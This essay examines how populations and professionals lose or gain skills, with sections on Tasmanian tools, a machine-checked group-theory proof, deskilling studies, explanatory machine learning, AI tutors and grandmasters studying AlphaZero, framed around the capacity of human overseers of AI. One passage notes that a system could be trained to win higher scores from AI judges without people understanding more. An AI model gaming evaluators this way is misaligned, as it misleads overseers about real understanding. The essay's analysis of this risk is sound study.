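A skill can also decline while people still practise and teach it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the islanders lost some technologies because too few people were learning from one another. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago.

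In Henrich's model, N people all try to copy the best practitioner, such as the best net maker. The typical copy falls short of the original by α. The copies also vary, with a spread of β, so a lucky or inventive learner sometimes surpasses the original. In the next round, everyone copies whoever is now the best.

The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. For the bell-like but lopsided curve that Henrich uses (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N copies beats the typical copy by β(ε + ln N) on average. Here ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577. The average change in skill per round is this gain minus the copying loss:

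change in skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, which happens when

ln N = α/β − ε

Suppose the typical copy falls 7 points short and the spread is 1 point, so α/β = 7. Then ln N = 7 − 0.577 = 6.423, and N is about 620. With fewer learners than that, the best learner in each generation is on average slightly worse than the best in the previous one, even though everyone copies the best teacher available.

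Raising α/β by 1 multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. The table applies the formula to three skills and to Henrich's illustrative drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to hold the skill | With 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | Improves | Improves |
| 8 | about 1,670 | Improves | Declines |
| 9 | about 4,550 | Declines | Declines |

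A smaller population can therefore lose its hardest skills while it keeps refining its easier ones. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners. He starts from an estimated 4,000 inhabitants and excludes children and whichever sex did not practise the skill. The lower figure also excludes older people. He did not measure α or β for any real tool, so the thresholds in the table are illustrations.

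In this model it helps if learners make different mistakes. If α stays at 7 and the spread falls from 1 to 0.8, the number of learners needed rises from about 620 to about 3,500. If all members of a profession learned from the same AI tutor, their errors might become more alike, which would reduce the spread. But a good tutor would also reduce α, and lowering it from 7 to 5.6 would bring the number back to about 620.

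### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Dwight Read objected in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools may simply have been adequate for the island. In his view, differences between hunter-gatherer toolkits are more closely related to environment and way of life than to population size. He also doubted the account of how people learn in Henrich's model. Henrich (2006) replied in the same journal, explaining among other things that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge.

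The 2004 paper already included a reply to the argument from environment. The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a maritime climate similar to Tasmania's but colder, hunted many of the same kinds of animals as the Tasmanians, and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The two peoples also numbered at least twice as many as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Climate alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Tasmanians' simpler tools, but a single comparison cannot establish that population size and contact made the difference.

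In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argue more broadly that models like Henrich's link population size to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. One such condition is that learners can find and copy the best practitioner in a whole population, but children in small societies often learn crafts from their parents.

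Henrich had allowed for some of this. If people sometimes copy the best practitioner and otherwise copy their parents, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The objection applies fully only if hardly anyone learns from outside the family. The evidence from Tasmania is less secure. Henrich acknowledges a dispute over whether the islanders ever fished, because the fish bones at one important site may have come from the stomachs of seals butchered there. He replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

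Experiments offer some support for the mechanism, though they don't show that it operated in Tasmania. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had people pass on a set of climbing knots over ten laboratory "generations". Later learners were all less skilled than the experts who started the chain, but skill fell faster when each learner could see one teacher than when each could see five. A difficult skill is therefore in real danger when the group learning it is small, though the Tasmanian case doesn't establish how small is too small.

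### A proof of 15,000 pages

The classification of finite simple groups is a hard case for preserving knowledge, even though mathematics ought to be the easiest kind to preserve, since a complete proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to the theorem, each of them belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in papers totaling about 15,000 pages.

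Very few people have known the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and many of them have since retired or died. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced its completion in the early 1980s, but one case relied on a manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. In *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), the historian Alma Steingart asked whether the classification proof could be "uninvented", a word she took from MacKenzie and Spinardi. The published proof would still exist, but specialists had learned to read it partly from one another.

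In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the work in 24 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that the process exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

With a machine-checked proof, someone who doubts the theorem no longer has to find one of the few people who know the argument, or take their word that the errors are harmless. The new proof is in one respect more complete than the old papers, because it must include even the steps that any specialist could fill in. A reader can also trace which results each step depends on, or change an assumption and see where the proof fails.

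A checker can verify that each step of a proof follows without any record of why the authors divided the problem as they did, what they had tried before, or which parts of the method might work elsewhere. Some of this understanding is in the original papers and the specialists' surveys, so the formal version is most useful alongside them. An AI tutor could perhaps work through all of it with a student. Whether group theorists retain this understanding depends on whether enough students want to learn it once people are no longer needed to preserve the theorem.

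Computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot worries about that supply of students across science. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), he argues that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will be tempted to hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, while the number of people able to evaluate and correct the systems slowly fell. He has no data yet to test this prediction. In Henrich's terms, he expects N to shrink in the most difficult subjects.

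### Doctors, programmers and pilots

The people already in these jobs may lose skill too. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI systems now do the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Better systems would then make oversight worse, because people would hand over more of the work.

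The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when automation misled them, even though they could have checked its output against other information. Psychologists call this kind of failure automation bias. A pilot who didn't check may still have been able to fly the aircraft well. Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to take the automation away and compare people's performance with their own earlier performance.

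In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

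The doctors were experienced, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. One of the study's figures supports these explanations. With AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The study cannot show whether their skill had fallen further than the system could make up for or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI.

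Anthropic's trial with programmers has a stronger design, but it tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin describe it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

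Engineers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used it. The quiz also came right after a short session, so it is weak evidence of what a year of such work would do.

People do sometimes seem to retain what they learn from an AI, however. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents. When the agents' AI assistant went down, those who had been using it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. But the assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it was spreading knowledge that some people already had. Customers' reactions also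 quickly showed whether a suggestion worked.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer, and they have kept some skills better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). With the automation off, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although many rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who actively followed the flight while it was automated kept these mental skills better.

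*The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots sometimes fly without the autopilot, and rules requiring overseers to show that they can override a system. Casner's results suggest that this practice should focus on diagnosis and planning the next step. A colonoscopist can practice by examining some patients without AI. Such practice is much harder to arrange for work that people could never do unaided, because there is no earlier human skill to maintain.

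## Experiments on explaining to people with more and less background

What people already know may limit how much they learn when someone teaches them a new skill. Psychologists have studied this with short texts and school lessons for more than fifty years. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments in which a machine selects what to teach.

### Texts that make no sense without context

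In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played students a passage about what would happen if some balloons popped. The sound would not reach the correct floor, a closed window would also block it, and a string might break on the instrument. Every word is familiar, but almost nobody can tell what is going on without a picture that shows a man in the street serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding up his loudspeaker. Students who saw the picture first recalled about 8 of the passage's 14 ideas on average. Those who saw it only after listening, or never saw it, recalled fewer than 4.

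Another of their passages describes a procedure in which "one pile may be sufficient depending on how much there is to do". As Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn point out in *Some context on context* (2020), the passage makes sense to anyone who learns that it is about washing clothes. Students who heard the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as the others, and hearing it afterwards did not help.

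A few seconds of context worked so well because the students already had every concept they needed. The balloon passage left out facts that the picture supplied. For the laundry passage, the students needed only a reminder, since they all knew how to wash clothes. An overseer might likewise follow an AI system's account much better if it began with the plan's purpose. But the word "laundry" wouldn't help a listener who had never heard of washing clothes, and Bransford and Johnson did not test anyone like that.

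Their students also knew they were confused, and rated the passages as hard to understand. But overseers reading a fluent explanation in familiar terms may not realize when they have misunderstood it.

### Baseball fans and good readers

Recht and Leslie (1988) tested whether prior knowledge matters less to people who are good at learning from text. They sorted 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16 by reading ability and knowledge of baseball. Each student read an account of half an inning, re-enacted it with figures, retold it, summarised it and picked out its most important sentences. Students who knew more about baseball did better on every task. Among students who knew little about baseball, good readers recalled and summarised no better than poor readers, according to a passage by Recht and Leslie quoted in Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus,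 Tips for Teachers)*.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn argue convincingly that this study doesn't prove that knowledge can make up for weak reading, though teachers often cite it as proof. Recht and Leslie left out students with very low vocabulary scores, so their "poor" readers were not very poor. With 16 students in each group, they could also easily have missed a modest difference. The two reading groups did not differ reliably on anything, which may only mean that they read about equally well. So the study is weak evidence that a clever generalist can't make up for missing background. It does show that knowing the subject helps a great deal, which few people would have doubted.

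A larger study suggests that a little background may hardly help. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little*, tested 3,534 high school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on how well they understood texts about it. Understanding rose only slightly with knowledge up to a threshold (a standardised slope of 0.18) and much more steeply above it (0.81). Some words, such as "ecosystem" and "habitat", predicted better than others which side of the threshold a student would be on.

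This looks like a more gradual version of the all-or-nothing jump in Taşkesen's model. If the pattern holds for overseers, a short briefing could leave them almost as confused as before, and whoever commissioned it might wrongly conclude that briefings don't work. However, the study compared different students at one time and did not test the effect of increasing a student's knowledge.

### Who learns most from a lesson

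All these experiments measured what people understood or remembered at the end, not whether people with more background gained more from the lesson. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bianca Simonsmeier and colleagues covered 8,776 results from studies that tested people before and after they were taught something. Scores before the lesson correlated well with scores after it (about 0.53), but hardly at all with gains (−0.06).

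The gain in that figure is the share of the remaining distance that a student covers:

normalised gain = (final score − starting score) ÷ (maximum score − starting score)

A student who goes from 20 to 60 out of 100 gains half of the points they were missing, and so does one who goes from 80 to 90. By this measure they learned equally well, but only the second student can do a task that requires a score of 85. An overseer's decision depends on the level they have reached, and prior knowledge was a good predictor of that level.

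The result counts against the idea behind Cohen and Levinthal's theory, that people who know more tend to learn faster. But it tells us little about people who lack a prerequisite altogether, because schools mostly put students in classes they are ready for. Studies of children learning fractions, for example, would include few who could not yet count. Chance also lowers the correlation a little, because a student who makes lucky guesses on the first test gets an inflated starting score and then seems to have gained less.

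Results also vary widely around the average. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimated that the correlation between prior knowledge and learning gains in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62, so prior knowledge sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hinders a lot. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (Brod, 2021) suggests that this is because knowledge helps reliably only if the learner thinks of it at the right moment, it bears on the task, and it agrees with the new material. The laundry passage failed the first condition. In an experiment that failed the second, football experts studied a list of animal names that were also team names, and later falsely remembered more unlisted team names than non-experts did.

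Brod illustrates the third condition with whales. People can easily add the fact that whales live in the Arctic Ocean to what they already believe. Learning that killer whales belong to the dolphin family takes more adjustment, and learning that whales are mammals means moving them from one branch of the animal kingdom to another. A machine concept that doesn't fit human categories would be like the last case, and experts have the most knowledge to rearrange. The meta-analysis can't show how often this happens because, although some of its studies measured misconceptions, none of those reported how misconceptions related to gains.

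### Help that gets in the way

People also need different explanations as they learn. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that teaching methods that work very well for beginners can stop working, or even do harm, when experienced learners use them. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an example in which explanatory notes on Shakespeare helped novices, but experts did better without them. The usual explanation is that novices' working memory is overloaded without the notes, while experts waste effort reading them and matching them to what they already know.

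A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod found that beginners learn more with more help, while advanced learners learn more with less. It drew on 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Often the extra help doesn't harm advanced learners but doesn't benefit them either. *Prior Knowledge and Integrated Metacognitive Support in Hypermedia Learning*, for example, found that helping learners plan and monitor their own study raised comprehension scores overall but had no clear effect on those who already knew the subject.

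A single written explanation will therefore probably be unsuitable for some overseers on a panel with mixed backgrounds, which is another reason to tailor explanations to each person.

### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, set out three standards for machine learning. A weak system gets better at a task as it sees more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the same data.

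Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the third standard into a measurement, which they call the explanatory effect:

E_ex = average score after studying with the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

Both groups answer new questions without help. If the group given the explanation averages 70 per cent and the other group 60, E_ex is 10 points. A negative value means the explanation did harm. This method tests understanding directly and is stricter than comparing people before and after a lesson, because people learn a lot from examples alone.

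Researchers in this tradition use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces short logical rules. These rules are much easier to put into words than the billions of numbers in a modern neural network, so explaining them has an unusually good chance of succeeding.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns learning the rules. They picture a learner as searching through all the strategies that could be built from familiar parts. Suppose each rule follows one of m patterns and has 1 + j slots, each of which takes one of p concepts. A strategy with n rules then has this many possible forms:

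mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

In the game they studied there were 4 patterns, 2 concepts and 3 slots, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule. The total grows very quickly:

| Rules in the strategy | Possible strategies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

Ai and colleagues expect that if the search is too big for working memory, learners will pick up only fragments of the strategy and play worse than they would with no explanation.

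The second limit concerns the mental effort of using the rules, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board. If applying the explained rule takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game, the explanation can't help, however easy it is to learn.

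For example, a player who wants to win in two moves can imagine a move, then every reply, then whether a winning move remains. Or the player can learn the shortcut of choosing a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins without imagining any replies.

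### An explanation that made players worse

Ai and colleagues first tried explaining noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but few people would notice. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and answered 15 more. During training, everyone saw which moves were right, and half also saw explanations of the machine's rules in words and pictures.

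The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Explanations made no difference to wins in one move, where there was nothing to shorten. On wins in two moves, the explained group did better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028). On wins in three moves, where the full strategy has seven rules, the explained group got worse after the explanation (p = 0.005), although the two groups had performed similarly at the start.

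The three-move explanation was correct. It told players to make exactly one pair, let the opponent block it, and then reach a position they could win in two moves. No participant described this strategy well afterwards, with or without help. Ai and colleagues think the players remembered part of it and applied that part badly. An overseer who hears a true account of a complicated plan could make the same mistake, and do worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

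The evidence for the window is weaker than the evidence that an explanation can do harm. Ai and colleagues derived the limits of learning (two rules for the online group and four for a group of students) from how much of the strategy participants could describe in this experiment, then used those limits to explain the same experiment's results. Someone should test the limits on a new game chosen in advance. The online analysis also left out people with unusually high or low starting scores. Only seven students saw explanations and two didn't, so the student group is too small to serve as a check.

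### Teaching the easier part first

If seven rules are too many to learn at once, a teacher can split them up. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* using merge sort, an efficient sorting method. Merge sort builds a long ordered row by merging shorter ones. Merging combines two ordered rows by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller one.

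Participants worked with pictures of fruit whose weights they could compare only two at a time on a balance. Half learned to merge and then to sort, and the other half did the opposite. Within each half, some also saw explanations of the machine's merging rules. The study recruited 124 people online and analyzed the 79 who scored near the average on a short reasoning test, or about 20 in each of the four groups.

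People who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (p = 0.001). Everyone had the same material, and only the order of the lessons differed. Taşkesen's model of prerequisites predicts such a benefit. But everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out this simpler explanation. A second sorting test a week later would have helped to settle the question.

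The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. Ai and colleagues had expected this for merging, because the machine's rule is no quicker to use than what people would work out for themselves. The explanations may have had a subtler benefit. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 of 20 used something like quicksort, another efficient method that nobody had taught them, at least once in training, and 13 did so in the test. The researchers identified the method by matching each person's comparisons against 24 sorting programs, and they looked at several methods in several groups, so this could easily be a chance finding.

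### Faulty circuits and the explanations AI judges preferred

In these experiments, people wrote the explanations by using templates to turn the machine's rules into sentences, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. Language models could do this for any subject, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do it well enough to teach people.

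The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspect gates most evenly. With eight suspects, a test that separates them four and four gives one bit of information whatever the result, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by its information, with the best available test set to 1. They also checked whether people had learned the general idea by asking them to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

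A logic-learning program worked out the strategy. Several language models then described its code in plain English, and another model combined the descriptions into one explanation. Three models rated the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They rated these explanations higher than those a single model wrote without help from the coding models, and higher than the handmade templates from the two earlier studies, including the game study, where the templates had taught people to find wins in two moves.

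Human experts then chose from the top quarter of explanations. For one of the three lessons, they had to pass over others that the AI judges had scored highly but that made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

The trial recruited 150 people and excluded six who took very long to answer the questions. Of the remaining 144, 40 studied alone, 62 received AI-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. In the tests that Ai and colleagues had registered in advance, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The trial therefore found no evidence that either kind of explanation taught people anything they wouldn't have learned alone.

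The researchers then split the participants by how well they did on their first trial. Among the 56 who started high, those with expert-written explanations did much better on circuits than those who studied alone (d = 1.08, or slightly more than one standard deviation). They also did better than those with AI-written explanations (d = 0.97), who did about as well as those who studied alone. The participants who started low did not show this benefit.

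This analysis was exploratory, and its three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, with 56 in total. Effects that stand out in such small groups tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. The comparison with self-study is also confounded, because both groups given explanations saw highlighted feedback that the self-taught group did not. The comparison between expert-written and AI-written explanations is fairer, because only the text differed. If the difference in results holds up, it may be due to length. The experts gave the deciding rule in a few words, while the AI-written versions were well organised but long.

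The short explanations helped the people who were already doing well, which is odd because research on expertise reversal suggests that beginners need help most. A brief statement of the rule is useful to someone who already sees that a test divides the suspects into two groups. Beginners who don't see this need an explanation that supplies the idea, and the longer text apparently failed to do so.

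The language models in this trial date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. The problem with the AI judges is more lasting. A developer could train a system to produce explanations that AI judges rate increasingly highly without ever learning whether people understood more. Ai and colleagues could tell whether people understood more only because they gave them new problems to solve.

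### Trials of AI tutors

Unlike a written explanation, a tutor can notice when a student is lost, ask questions and go back a step. A well-known warning about AI tutors comes from a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In mathematics practice sessions, some students had only their notes and textbook, some could also use an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and some used a version that gave hints instead of the answer. The ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent.

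Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chat scored 17 per cent lower than the students with textbooks, who had never had AI. The hinting version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than the textbook students, despite scoring far higher in practice. Much of what looked like learning was students passing on the AI's answers. The students who used the ordinary chat did not realise they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's trial with programmers found a similar loss on a quiz straight after the work.

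Other trials have gone better. In a 2025 paper, Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a trial with 194 physics students. Each student learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. The typical learning gain was about twice as large with the tutor as in class, and most students spent less time with the tutor. But students took the test soon after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how long the advantage lasted. Harvard physics students also have more background than most learners.

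A later trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, with 165 students in British secondary schools, came closer to testing whether AI can supply prerequisites. Human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved about three-quarters of its messages with little or no change. Students taught by the supervised AI then solved 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, while students taught by human tutors alone solved 61 per cent. The difference is small, but performance on the next topic is a good measure because a student who has really learned a prerequisite should find that topic easier.

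These results suggest that AI tutors can fill gaps in people's background if they make the learner do the work. In all three trials, however, people who already understood the material helped to prepare the lessons. Teachers gave the Turkish hinting tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and the Harvard instructors wrote step-by-step answers for theirs. The models used are now well behind the best, and a current model could probably prepare such notes on school mathematics without help.

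If only a machine has the knowledge, nobody could check the notes, and no teacher has yet seen which mistakes learners make. The tutor would have to discover the prerequisites by watching where people fail, as good teachers do with a new course. It would also need a test of learners' understanding that did not rely on its own judgment of how well the lesson went. Chess provides such a test, because a student who has understood a new idea should find better moves. This is one reason the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas are a useful case.

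## Chess and Go players who studied superhuman programs

The best chess and Go programs are far stronger than any human player, and professional players have strong reason to learn from them. Researchers can score players' moves, so they don't have to rely on players' own sense of what they have understood. Players and programs both see the whole board, so the programs' advantage comes from greater capability rather than extra information.

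But people may not be able to learn what makes a program strong. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) suggests that superhuman ability may come from raw computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. No grandmaster can learn to examine thousands of positions a second, so players could learn little from a program that won only by doing this.

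### A complete answer book for one chess ending

An endgame database records the correct result of every position with a given small set of pieces. A computer builds one by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards. A player can look up which moves win and how long the win will take, but not why those moves work.

One such ending is king and two bishops against king and knight. Since the nineteenth century, chess books had treated one defensive set-up in it as a draw. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a database he had built to show that the bishops usually win anyway, though it can take as many as 66 accurate moves.

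*A Database as a Second* (a second is a player's assistant) describes a rare case in which this knowledge helped in a serious game. At the Linares tournament in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could turn into this ending. Timman studied publications on the computer analysis and won when play resumed. According to the article, databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play, although they gave perfect knowledge of many endings.

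Timman had unusual advantages. He knew roughly which position he would face, he had time to prepare, and others had already published analyses of the database. One win cannot show how much of the ending he understood, or whether he would have won without the preparation.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched for new ideas in two layers, whose lists contain 16,384 numbers each.

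They represent a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a single score, which should show how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same search. If a concept is the reason for the plan, its score should be higher along the preferred line. The calculation is

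make |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … as small as possible, while keeping v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

- v is the list of weights.
- z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers t moves into the preferred line.
- z⁻ₜ is its list of numbers t moves into the worse line.
- v·z is the score, the sum of each number times its weight.

Suppose the network used only three numbers. After one move they are (3, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 6) in the worse one, and after two moves they are (4, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 2). The weights (0.5, 0, 0) make the preferred line's score higher by 1 at both steps. So do the weights (0, −1, −1), but their sizes add up to 2 instead of 0.5. The method therefore chooses the first set, which uses only one of the three numbers. (A real calculation has to demand some minimum difference in score, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

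Keeping the total small makes the weights sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. The problem is also convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

To find ideas that people might not know, researchers looked at positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. Because both versions were very strong, an idea that explained the difference between them was unlikely to be a basic one.

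### Two filters

The search produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. For each one, they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the weights gave AlphaZero's preferred line the higher score. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

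After 50 training passes through a small, good set of prototypes, the student played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The second filter removed concepts that seemed to be present in human play. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns in each set of resulting numbers. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, regardless of the number of patterns used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

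The test gives indirect evidence that a concept is new to people. It runs human games through AlphaZero's network, so it could miss an idea that grandmasters have but the network does not represent. Grandmasters may also know an idea that rarely appears in games. The overall difference between AlphaZero's games and the human games was also modest. At one layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer.

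### Four grandmasters take the test

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, whom they describe as current and former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. There were three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
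3. The grandmaster tried four new puzzles for each concept.

Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, or 24 to 32 if repeated puzzles are counted once. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. They didn't tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. They also gave no verbal explanations, which avoided having to invent words for a machine's concepts.

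In one of the puzzles the grandmasters had to solve, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

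| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives the last figure as 44 per cent, which would be 7 out of 16. All four players improved either way. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

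The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each concept counts as one observation and scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error is at least 0.3. Chance alone would still not often produce a gain this large, but the evidence for a real improvement would be much weaker than the published figure suggests.

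### A concept that one grandmaster partly learned

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that the researchers describe only loosely. It involves improving the position of one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, often while planning a long-term sacrifice.

In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero reached the same square by a seemingly pointless detour. It first sent the bishop further forward to threaten a piece, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. A queen is conventionally worth nine points and those two pieces six, so this trade normally loses. Here it gives White the better position,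 but it would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to advance and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster understood the queen move's purpose and could explain several of its benefits, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

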